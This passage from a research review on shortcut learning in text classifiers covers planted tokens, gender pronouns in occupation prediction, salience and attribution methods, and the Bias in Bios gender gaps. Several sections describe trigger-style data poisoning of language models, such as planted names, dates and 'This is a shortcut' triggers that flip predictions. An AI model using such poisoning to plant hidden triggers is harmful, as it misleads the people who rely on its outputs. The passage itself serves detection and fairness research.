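| Positive | 96.78% | 84.09% | 54.30% |
| Negative | 33.43% | 69.91% | 87.41% |

The loss is 84.09 − 54.30 = 29.79 points for positive reviews and 69.91 − 33.43 = 36.48 points for negative ones, which gives an ACAC of 33.14 points. By design, ACAC excludes cases where the name indicates the right label. In those cases, the shortcut raises accuracy by 12.69 points for positive reviews and 17.50 for negative ones. Averaging over both planted names would offset much of the loss with these gains, reducing the apparent effect from 33 points to about nine.

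The 0.3% is 72 of 24,862 reviews (the paper once misprints it as 0.03%). At 1%, or about 250 reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every test review with the wrong actor. At 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, the effect was already significant.

Eshuijs and colleagues also varied purity, the share of a name's appearances that fall in the class it is linked to. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, accuracy still dropped by four points. At that level, the name appeared in about 20 reviews from its linked class and five from the other, which was enough to affect GPT-2's predictions.

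The shortened reviews may help explain why so few examples are enough. GPT-2 scored only 77% on reviews with their original actors, so the text often left the sentiment unclear. On such texts the model makes large errors, which it can reduce by using the name. A planted name might have less influence where the rest of the text makes the sentiment clear.

"He" is far more frequent than any of these names, occurring in 475 of the thousand invented biographies with a purity of 89.5%. If a name that appears 25 times at 80% purity can shift predictions, a pronoun this common could easily do so too. But names and pronouns differ in more than frequency and purity, and ActorCorr tests only names. Eshuijs and colleagues used the dataset mainly to trace how the name affects the label inside GPT-2, where a few late components account for most of the effect.

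### Shortcuts in style and subject matter

Zhou and colleagues, whose experiment with "honestly" appears in the first section, planted seven types of shortcut, not all of them particular words. Each type appears more often with some labels than with others. "Honestly", for example, appeared in none of the texts labelled "neutral", a third of those labelled "amusement", two thirds of "joy" and all of "excitement". The researchers can weaken this link with a setting that multiplies the probabilities.

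A Llama model created the style shortcuts by rewriting texts in formal or casual language, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The concept shortcuts were comments on a beer's aroma or appearance, added to beer reviews. The task there was to predict the rating of the beer's palate, meaning how it feels in the mouth. The table gives BERT's accuracy at the strongest setting, averaged over five runs. The first five rows come from the emotion data and the last two from the beer reviews.

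| Planted shortcut | Same link as in training | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|
| One word ("honestly") | 91.4% | 20.3% |
| Any of 15 synonyms of "honestly" | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| A country instead of a city | 91.5% | 33.7% |
| Formal instead of casual language | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Shakespeare's style instead of Hemingway's | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| A comment on aroma instead of appearance | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| An aroma comment with the same rating | 91.2% | 69.5% |

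BERT relied on all seven shortcuts, though much less on subject matter than on words and style. The beer results aren't fully comparable because the data and task differ. The rewriting may also have made the emotions in the texts less clear, since accuracy with the authors' styles was low even when the original link between style and label was kept.

In the experiment with countries and cities, each text began with a sentence naming where the reviewer supposedly wrote it, and none of the places used in the test had appeared in training. BERT's accuracy still fell from 91.5% to 33.7%, so it must have linked the label to countries as a category rather than to specific names. It had presumably learned which names belong together from its earlier training on general text. A biography classifier could likewise learn to use gender as a category from "he" and "she", and then respond to "Mrs" or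 "actress" even if those words were rare in its training data.

### Tokens planted in large language models

People often use a large language model as a classifier without training it further, by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt before the text to classify. The explanation of shortcuts in terms of training errors therefore doesn't apply directly, but planted tokens still have an effect.

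Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, put four examples into the prompt and added a trigger to those with one particular label. The trigger was either a common word such as "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label. When the trigger was a word, the accuracy of the larger of two GPT-2 models fell from 63.5% to 22.0% on one collection of film reviews. When it was the sentence, the accuracy of OPT-13B, a later and larger model from Meta, fell from 96.0% to 62.3% on another collection.

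Tang and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the trigger had merely confused the models. Accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points when triggers appeared only in the prompt, and by less than four when they appeared only in the test text. The large losses therefore required triggers in both, which is consistent with the models having learned the link from the examples. Putting the trigger in one of eight examples was enough, and caused a larger drop than putting it in half of them. Shakespearean and biblical style also worked as triggers.

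Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. Their results only partly support this. With the word trigger, the smaller GPT-2 model lost one point on average and the larger one lost 34, but the smaller model scored about 50% to begin with, so it had hardly learned the task. Among the OPT models, the sentence trigger on product reviews lowered the smallest model's score by 50 points and the largest model's by 35.

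Planted tokens also affect models that do receive further training. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. They inserted one date, such as "2014-09-25", into every training review of one class, and later into all 25,000 test reviews. A model trained with dates in the negative reviews labelled 24,686 of the test reviews negative. When the dates were in the positive reviews instead, the model labelled 24,488 positive. Without planted dates in training, the split was 14,003 to 10,997.

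Most of the other experiments by Mateos Salles and colleagues use a different measure, the gap in accuracy between a test set with planted tokens and a clean one. The planted tokens indicate the correct label, so the gap shows how much they help. In the heavier version, the researchers altered half of the examples in one class and inserted enough tokens to equal 10% of each text's length. The largest gap for Bias in Bios was only 1.06 points, which seems encouraging for occupation classifiers.

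It isn't, because the measure leaves almost no room for a larger gap. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies of all classes, and the two test sets differ only in the altered examples of one class. If there are $K$ classes and a share $s$ of one class is altered, then

$$\text{largest possible gap} = \frac{s}{K}$$

With $s$ at one half, the maximum possible gap is 25 points for film reviews with two labels, 10 points for questions with five possible answers, and about 1.8 points for the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios. The largest gaps that Mateos Salles and colleagues found were 20.1, 10.0 and 1.06 points, so even the gap for occupations is more than half of its maximum.

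The same arithmetic applies to larger models. Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) had a gap of 12.3 points on film reviews. If only a quarter of the test reviews had changed, its accuracy on those reviews must have differed by about 49 points. The gap for Llama 3 8B, a third of that size, was just under one point. This doesn't prove that Llama would be unaffected by a misleading date, because a model that already classifies nearly all clean reviews correctly can't gain much from a helpful date.

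Training the smallest model for longer reduced the gap but didn't remove it. In the version with the fewest trainable weights, the gap was 20.1 points after 500 steps and 5.3 after 30,000. Token position made little difference. When Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted many country names or formatting tags, the effects were similar to those of dates.

### From planted tokens to natural pronouns

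Unlike a pronoun, a planted "#0" is perfectly reliable, has no prior meaning and is unrelated to the rest of the text. BERT may already have learned to link "she" to some occupations from its training on general text, which could make it rely more on the pronoun. That training could also help it use the description of the work instead. Experiments with meaningless symbols can't show which effect is stronger.

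Models don't always rely on natural correlations, as Ravuru and Srivastava found when they edited real patterns out of texts. Models rely on planted tokens more consistently, partly because researchers design the tokens for that purpose. Bastings and colleagues chose the 20% share so that the model would learn the shortcut without losing accuracy on the original task.

Researchers can make a planted shortcut more natural by selecting texts instead of altering them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) does this with restaurant reviews. Its training set keeps only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, 4,038 in all, and its test set holds 4,279 counterexamples. Reviewers wrote every sentence. But reviews that mention ambiance may also be longer or concern more expensive restaurants, and a model could use those differences. Selection keeps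 the text realistic but makes it less certain which feature the model uses, and the same is true of Pruthi and colleagues' experiment with surgeons and physicians.

With commercial language models, even the training data are uncertain. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models link sentence structure to subject area, but calls its findings for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because the researchers could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2, the instruction data where they studied the link. Someone who tests such a model with "he" and "she" can measure how its answers change, but can't trace the change to a skew in data that nobody outside the company has examined.

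## Tests of methods for detecting a shortcut

A developer who takes over a finished occupation classifier usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for, as researchers who plant a token do. The developer may turn to a salience method, which scores each token by its importance to a prediction. Most tools display these scores as highlights, but different methods can highlight different words. When Bastings and colleagues applied four methods to BERT's prediction for one short film review, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from one method, the lowest from two and a middling one from the fourth, so a developer who suspected the classifier of relying on famous names would have learned very little from them.

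### Four ways to score a word

A network such as BERT first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that its later layers process. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and let $s$ be the score that the classifier gives to one label, such as "surgeon". The gradient method measures how steeply this score changes when the embedding changes slightly:

$$g_i = \nabla_{e_i}\, s$$

Each token's embedding in BERT has 768 numbers, so the gradient for one token is a list of 768 slopes, which the user has to reduce to a single score. One way is to take their mean. Another is to take their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, which measures their overall size and ignores their signs.

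Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results, giving $g_i \cdot e_i$. This estimates how much the token raised or lowered the score.

Suppose a toy classifier uses only two numbers per token and reads "She repairs hearts". The table gives invented values for the "surgeon" score.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Mean | L2 norm | Gradient times input |
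|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | (1, 2) | (3, −3) | 0 | 4.24 | −3 |
| repairs | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| hearts | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 3 |

The L2 norm ranks "she" first because the score is most sensitive to it. The mean ranks it last because its slopes of 3 and −3 cancel out. Gradient times input also ranks it last, but for a better reason, since "she" lowers the "surgeon" score in this sentence.

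A network that is already certain may barely react to a small change in any token, even one it depended on. Integrated gradients try to get around this. The method starts from a baseline $b$ that carries no information, such as a text made up of placeholder tokens. It then moves towards the real text in $m$ small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{e_i}\, s\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(e-b)\right)$$

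LIME needs no access to the inside of the network. It hides random subsets of the words, records the classifier's score for each altered text $z$, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_{w,\,c}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(s(z) - c - \sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, $c$ is a constant, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to altered texts that resemble the original. The weight $w_j$ is the salience of word $j$. If the "surgeon" score tends to be two points higher when "she" is hidden, the weight of "she" is about −2.

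### Results on planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues used two measures of how near the top a method ranks the planted tokens. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ planted tokens that appear among a method's $k$ highest-ranked tokens, averaged over all texts in the test set $D$:

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\, \cap\, \text{planted}_k(x)|}{k}$$

The value of $k$ is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the other types. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to read, on average, to find every planted token. Suppose the order of "#0" and "#1" in a review determines its label, and a method ranks "#0" first and "#1" 24th. The method's precision on this review is 0.5 and its rank is 24, while a perfect method would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

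The table averages precision over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type. A random ranking of the tokens would score about 0.05.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.84 | 0.66 |
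| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

For BERT, the L2 norm found nearly all the planted tokens. Its lowest precision in any combination was 0.87, on long film reviews. For the LSTMs, it was among the weaker choices, while gradient times input did well. Bastings and colleagues hypothesize that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer.

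A method's settings can affect its results as much as the choice of method. Replacing the L2 norm with the mean reduced precision on BERT from 0.98 to 0.42, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel out, as they do for "she" in the toy example. For integrated gradients, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference, but changing the baseline did. Explaining the probability instead of the raw score barely affected gradient methods other than integrated gradients, since it multiplies every token's gradient by the same number and so preserves the tokens' ranking. Integrated gradients had an average precision of only 0.27 on BERT when used to explain the probability with a baseline of padding tokens.

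Good results on simple shortcuts didn't carry over to harder ones. That last configuration scored 0.81 on the single-token shortcut in short reviews and 0.10 on the ordered pair in the same reviews. LIME had a precision of 0.77 on long reviews where one token counted only if another was present, but its mean rank was 97. It ranked both tokens at the top in most of the reviews, but when it missed one, that token tended to be far down the list. A developer might then see "3" highlighted and not notice that "out of 10" also mattered.

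These results come from one training run per model. The planted tokens were also new symbols, whereas a biography repeats its pronouns. A salience method may therefore split the importance among several copies of "she" and give each a modest score.

### Salience methods on pronouns

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested salience methods on actual pronouns. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular classic books and wrote a "she", a "he" and a "they" version of each. The classifier's task is to identify the version. The rest of the sentence changes only where grammar requires it, so only the altered words can explain the label.

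GECO consists of two datasets. One changes only the words that refer to the subject of a sentence, turning "She touches the heart of her Aunt" into "He touches the heart of his Aunt". The other changes every gendered word, so the aunt also becomes an uncle. The subject-only dataset is harder because a model also has to work out whose gender it is meant to classify.

Their measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the total importance that a method gives to the altered words:

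$$\text{MA} = \sum_j a_j h_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the importance of word $j$, scaled so that the values in a sentence add up to 1, and $h_j$ is 1 for altered words and 0 for the rest. If a method gives the words of "She loves her dog" values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its mass accuracy is 0.8, the total for "She" and "her". A method can score well by highlighting only "She", which is fair because a model may need only one of the altered words.

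Integrated gradients did best on every version of BERT. LIME and Gradient SHAP, a related method that averages gradients over random baselines, came next. But most scores on the subject-only dataset were below 0.25, so in those cases over three quarters of the importance went to words unrelated to the label. None of the methods did as well as simply scoring words by their covariance with the label, which ignores the model.

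Different measures may explain why integrated gradients succeeded when Bastings and colleagues found the plain gradient far better for BERT. Precision depends on how the words are ranked, while mass accuracy depends on the share the pronoun receives. If a method gives "she" a share of 0.2 in a 15-word sentence and each other word about 0.06, "she" ranks first and precision is perfect, but mass accuracy is only 0.2. A good ranking is enough for a developer who wants to know which word to investigate. Working out how much of a prediction came from the pronoun also requires accurate shares, and on this evidence the shares are usually inaccurate.

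Wilming and colleagues also varied how much of BERT they trained. Explanation methods gave more importance to the altered words when the researchers retrained or adjusted BERT's embeddings than when they trained only the final layer. Accuracy on the dataset with all gendered words changed was nearly the same, at 99.8% and 98.7%. The researchers conclude that the original embeddings contain gender associations, which lead the methods to give importance to words such as "kitchen" or "car". This is plausible, but training the embeddings on this task could also make "she", "he" and "they" easier to tell apart, which would have a similar effect even without earlier bias. Explanations were also much better for a small network trained from scratch on GECO, but that network had only one attention layer as well as no earlier training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of bias.

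Wilming and colleagues stress that "correct" here means associated with the label in the data, and that a model may use other words. If BERT relied on "kitchen" to guess "she", a method that highlighted "kitchen" would describe the model accurately but score lower for doing so. A low score can therefore reflect a poor method or a biased model, and a developer can't tell which from the highlights. Bastings and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by first confirming that their networks used the planted tokens.

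Attention weights control how much each token contributes when a network combines information across a text. Pruthi and colleagues found that a model can assign low attention weights to pronouns and still rely on them, so these weights are not a safe substitute for salience scores.

### Tracing a prediction back to the training texts

A salience method can only highlight words in the text in front of it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues wanted to show what a model had picked up from its training data, so they combined salience with instance attribution, which estimates how strongly each training example influenced a given prediction. Their combination, training-feature attribution, highlights the words that made a training example influential. One version takes the gradient of the influence $I$ on a test example $z_t$ with respect to the words of training text $x_i$, whose label is $y_i$:

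$$\nabla_{x_i} I(z_t, x_i, y_i)$$

One method makes a short list of suspected shortcuts from the 10% of training texts with the highest influence on a prediction and the 10% with the lowest. It picks out the top word in each text, then counts which words come up most often. If a classifier wrongly labels a female surgeon a nurse, "she" might head the list because it appears often in influential biographies of nurses.

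One test used the numerical ratings that BERT relies on in film reviews, as described in the first section. For each of 100 reviews with a rating, it checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words.

| Method | Reviews where a number was in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| Influential training texts, without highlighting | 0% |
| Gradient | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% |
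| Training-feature attribution, six versions | 48% to 99% |

The best versions work very well, but results vary widely. The versions combine two ways of finding influential texts with three ways of extracting words, and the same extraction method scored 99% with one way of finding texts and 48% with the other. A developer who didn't already know the shortcut couldn't tell which version to trust. The salience scores may also understate how well gradients can work, since Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the gradients, the setting that did so poorly for Bastings and colleagues. All the tested reviews also contained a rating, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a suitable set of test examples the biggest caveat to their approach.

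The researchers also searched for unknown shortcuts in a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Salience scores and training-feature attribution both highlighted seemingly irrelevant tokens, including "you" and "@", and training-feature attribution also highlighted "is". To check whether the model relied on these tokens, they masked each one and counted how many predictions changed. Masking "you" changed 13.6% of predictions and masking "is" changed 12.5%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. This step matters most because it tests the model directly and doesn't depend on whether the highlights were right.

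### Whether explanations help people

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked nine graduate students in machine learning to find planted shortcuts in film reviews. The shortcuts were the pronouns, first names and adjectives from the previous section. Each student completed three tasks, with a different method and type of shortcut in each. For each task, they saw ten misclassified reviews and could enter their own texts to see how the model responded.

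| What the students saw | Shortcuts found | Average queries to the model | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training texts | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients on the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training texts with highlights | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Highlights helped, but even with the best method the students missed more than half of the shortcuts. They also had an advantage over most developers because they had been told that certain words were linked to the sentiment. The results don't separate pronouns from names and adjectives, so they can't show whether pronouns were easier to spot. Nine students would also have been too few for a meaningful comparison.

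People are worse at detecting a shortcut when nobody tells them to expect one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays and on dog photographs in which the images of one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on this feature if adding it to images from other classes made the network assign over 85% of them to the class that had the feature in training.

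They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier, and warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. Participants saw a salience map, a measure of how much the model used certain concepts, a set of influential training images, or just the predictions. Without a warning, none of the explanations helped them detect the shortcut. With a warning, only the concept measure helped, and only when the shortcut was a visible mark.

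Reliance on the tag is hard to detect partly because images without the tag can't reveal it, and a person who doesn't suspect it has no reason to look at images with the tag. Salience maps also suggested that normal networks relied on a mark they didn't use. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using these maps only to confirm a specific suspicion about a visible feature. One should choose inputs that contain the feature and compute the map for the class it is thought to favour. For example, to check whether "she" counts towards "nurse", one would explain the "nurse" score for biographies that contain "she", even if the classifier chose another occupation.

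One of these problems doesn't arise with pronouns, because almost every biography contains them and a developer will see one in nearly any example. But a highlighted "she" could still be a false alarm, and people may not find it suspicious because the word is so common.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained 100 image classifiers that relied on a planted mark and 100 that didn't. They also trained a separate program to tell from an explanation which kind of classifier had produced it, and tested it on classifiers left out of its training. On simple images of shapes, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time with salience maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than chance even on images without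 the mark.

This is evidence that the human reader is part of the problem. Developers can't yet use such a program in practice, because training it requires many classifiers known to rely on the shortcut, and building those requires already knowing the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues therefore present their result as a reason to develop new techniques.

### Searching for patterns and testing them by removal

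Ravuru and Srivastava fully automate the search. Their system, UNMASK, first shows GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, small batches of training texts without their labels and prompts it for surface patterns. Each pattern must include a rule that a computer can run. One rule for natural language inference is true if the second sentence contains a word such as "no" or "never". A rule for biographies could be true if the text contains "she".

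The system then runs each rule on the training data and tests whether it is associated with a label. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, remain significant after a correction for the number of tests, and pass again on held-out data. For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty rules left 172, and the statistical tests and a final ranking reduced these to ten.

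To find out which patterns a model uses, UNMASK first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different. For patterns that pass, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The effect is the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label $y$:

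$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}})$$

Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The largest fall for BERT was 15 points, for pairs of sentences that shared more than two words. Removing negation words lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by 7.9 points.

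The tenth pattern combines a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second. It had the highest odds ratio but failed the test. Ravuru and Srivastava treat this as proof that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance, but the pattern might well have passed with more examples. They had only 27 usable edits for it, compared with 421 for negation, and the average fall was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negation. Their claim that RoBERTa is immune to three patterns that BERT uses also rests on fairly small samples of 47 to 78 edits.

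A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. However, when a text contained several of the patterns, the system usually removed them together, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of any one pattern.

Removing sentiment words from film reviews changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, so UNMASK confirmed none of them as shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that such words are what the task measures, but their results on toxic comments fit poorly with this explanation. Insults such as "idiot" are also part of what that task measures, yet removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, the largest effect of any pattern.

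A simpler explanation is that a review contains many signs of its sentiment, while a single phrase can make a comment toxic. If so, a test that removes one word will miss reliance on a clue that the text repeats in other forms. A test that changes only "she" could fail in the same way if the biography still contained "her" or "Mrs", so a test of pronouns should change all such words at once.

### What the discovered patterns are good for

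Ravuru and Srivastava used the same rules to divide the training data into groups without human labels. They grouped examples by correct label and by whether a pattern was present, balanced the group sizes, and retrained the classifier. The best method for CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, was deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer. The table gives the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each combination of label and identity.

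| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Retraining with discovered groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |

Earlier research had reached 70.1% for BERT with groups that people labelled by hand, so the automatic groups worked about as well. BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Single-word patterns that had passed the same statistical tests gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.2%, so the more complex rules helped. With a different retraining method, though, single words did better, with 69.3% against 66.0% for the complex rules.

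The removal test made little difference here. For BERT, a stricter version that removed each pattern separately excluded one of the ten patterns. Retraining with all ten gave 70.7%, about a point less than with nine, while results varied by about two points between training runs.

Retraining with a different method also helped in natural language inference. On HANS, a test where common rules of thumb fail, BERT improved from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa from 74.5% to 78.6%. Deep feature reweighting did not give BERT a similar gain, and it lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points.

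The search on CivilComments missed "male" and "female", which is its most telling result for gender. Either GPT-4o proposed no rule for these words or a later step removed it; only ten of 1,695 proposals survived. In a collection of biographies, where pronouns are much more strongly correlated with the labels, a rule for "she" would easily pass the statistical tests if the language model proposed it. But a developer who cares about gender should test the pronouns directly rather than rely on an automatic search to find them.

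## Gender gaps in predicting occupation from real biographies

Real biographies show how much a gendered shortcut matters when the text also contains other information about a person's career. Most of the evidence comes from Bias in Bios, a dataset used in several experiments in the earlier sections. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that begin with two capitalised words followed by "is a" and a job title, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merged variants such as "economics professor" into "professor", and removed duplicates. This left 397,340 biographies, with professors the most common (118,400) and rappers the least (1,406).

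The biography's opening sentence supplies the correct label, and the classifier receives only the rest. For Nancy Lee, it has to predict "nurse" from her degree and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient education.

The gender labels come from the pronouns in the biographies. People usually write such biographies themselves, or someone who knows them does, so the pronouns probably match how the subject identifies. But the dataset has only two genders, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither. This is a serious limit for a study of gender discrimination, but it matters less for a study of pronoun shortcuts, which mainly compares people called "he" with people called "she". It still leaves open what a classifier does with "they".

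De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, records only which words occur and gives each one a weight. Another averages the embeddings of the words in a biography. The most complex, a recurrent neural network, reads the words in order. The researchers trained each kind once on the full text and once on scrubbed text, from which they had deleted the subject's first name, all forms of "he" and "she", and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms".

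### The true positive rate gap

The true positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places there. For gender $g$ and occupation $y$,

$$\text{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\, Y = y)$$

where $Y$ is the correct occupation, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one and $G$ the person's gender. The true positive rate gap is the difference between the genders:

$$\text{Gap}_{y} = \text{TPR}_{\text{women},y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}$$

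The measure compares only people who hold the job, so a shortage of female surgeons doesn't create a gap by itself. The bag-of-words classifier trained with pronouns correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points.

Surgeons fit a pattern in which the classifier's errors tend to favour women more as the share of women in an occupation rises. The table gives the correlation between the gender gap and the share of women across the 28 occupations. Its last column shows how many predictions changed when the researchers swapped the pronouns, a test described below.

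| Classifier | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions changed by a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The correlation measures how consistent this pattern is, not how large the gaps are. If every gap shrank to a tenth of its size, the correlation would stay the same. The drop from 0.85 to 0.74, about an eighth, therefore doesn't measure how much scrubbing reduced the gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that scrubbing reduced the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but that some occupations still had very large gaps.

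### How a gap compounds an imbalance

Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. In a group of 10,000 surgeons with the same gender mix, the classifier would correctly identify 796 of the 1,460 women and 6,063 of the 8,540 men. Women would make up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that this always happens when the classifier does worse on the underrepresented gender. Let $\pi$ be that gender's share of the occupation. By Bayes' theorem, its odds among the people correctly found are

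$$\frac{P(G = g \mid Y = \hat{Y} = y)}{P(G \neq g \mid Y = \hat{Y} = y)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}_{g,y}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{other},y}}$$

The first fraction is the gender's odds before classification. If that gender has the lower true positive rate, the second fraction is below 1, so the odds fall. For female surgeons, the odds fall from 0.171 to 0.171 × 0.768 = 0.131, a share of 11.6%.

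The theorem assumes that $\pi$ is below one half, but the proof doesn't use this assumption, because a lower true positive rate reduces any group's share. The assumption only separates the cases where the classifier worsens an imbalance from those where it happens to correct one.

The theorem also covers only correct predictions. A recruiter who searches for surgeons would see everyone the classifier labels a surgeon, including people it mislabels. If most of the mislabeled people are male physicians, women could make up less than 11.6% of the recruiter's list.

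A single round of this has a modest effect, but repeated rounds compound it. If the same two rates applied to surgeons ten times in a row, the share of women would fall from 14.6% to 1.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds with the recurrent network, starting from several different imbalances. They fitted a straight line to the gap against an occupation's gender mix, so the gap widened as the minority shrank. Because a gap of 20 points could mean rates of 60% and 80% or of 70% and 90%, they plotted a range of outcomes. In these simulations, the underrepresented gender's share kept falling.

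The simulation makes the strong assumption that the candidates in each round are exactly the people the classifier got right in the round before. Nobody new enters the occupation, finds work another way, or gets in through a classifier's mistake. The simulation also predicts how a single occupation would change from a line that describes differences between occupations at one time. It therefore shows what repeated filtering would do under these assumptions, and is not a forecast for surgeons.

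Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a related loop on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They first trained it on 27,752 of the biographies. Then, for five rounds, they had it complete biographies from their first 30 tokens and trained it further on the results. To measure bias, they had the model choose between the correct occupation and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. A summary measure of the gender gaps across occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 77.4%.

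When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the summary gap rose to 18.8 by the second round but was back at 13.5 by the fifth, when accuracy had dropped to 71.7%. The amplification therefore depends on how the model generates the text. Proskurina and colleagues present rising bias as an early warning of other damage, and the first round supports them. The gap grew by about three points in both versions, while scores on a general knowledge test barely moved in one and fell by less than two points in the other.

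### What a pronoun swap can answer

The gap is measured between different people with different careers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of gender indicators. To test that effect, De-Arteaga and colleagues kept the trained classifiers and changed the test biographies, deleting first names and swapping the remaining indicators to the opposite gender. All three classifiers relied on gender indicators to some degree. The bag-of-words classifier changed its prediction for 5.5% of the biographies, or about 5,500 people.

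The changes in prediction often follow stereotypes. The classifier labeled some female surgeons as physicians or professors and some female rappers as models, but it identified their occupations correctly after the swap gave their biographies male pronouns. It also labeled some male paralegals as attorneys and some male interior designers as architects until the swap changed their pronouns to female ones.

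De-Arteaga and colleagues also list percentages for these pairs, such as 7.1% for paralegals mistaken for attorneys. They define this figure as a share of the male paralegals whom the classifier got right only after the swap. That can't be correct, because the shares for all 27 wrong occupations would then have to add up to 100%. No other wrong occupation for paralegals exceeds 3.3%, so the total is at most 92.9%. The percentages probably refer to a larger group, perhaps all male paralegals, so they are more reliable for identifying common confusions than for measuring how often they occur.

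Swapping the gendered words in a biography shows only what the classifier would predict for the same text with the other gender's words. The second question is what it would predict if the person were of the other gender. A man with the same talents as a given woman might have chosen another specialism, attended another school or described himself differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues regard the second question as arguably the more interesting one, but nobody can answer it by editing a text.

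The swap can also miss part of a classifier's reliance on gender, because proxies such as "husband" stay in the text. But some of the changes may come from deleting first names such as "Nancy", because the researchers compared the swapped texts with originals that still contained them. The 5.5% is an average over everyone, so the share may be much larger where two occupations have similar biographies.

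### Why scrubbing falls short

If men and women in the same occupation wrote identical kinds of biographies apart from the gender indicators, scrubbing would be enough. A classifier that sees only the scrubbed text $\tilde{x}$ would receive the same mix of texts for both genders, so it would find the same share of each:

$$P(\tilde{x} \mid \text{woman},\, y) = P(\tilde{x} \mid \text{man},\, y) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{TPR}_{\text{women},y} = \text{TPR}_{\text{men},y}$$

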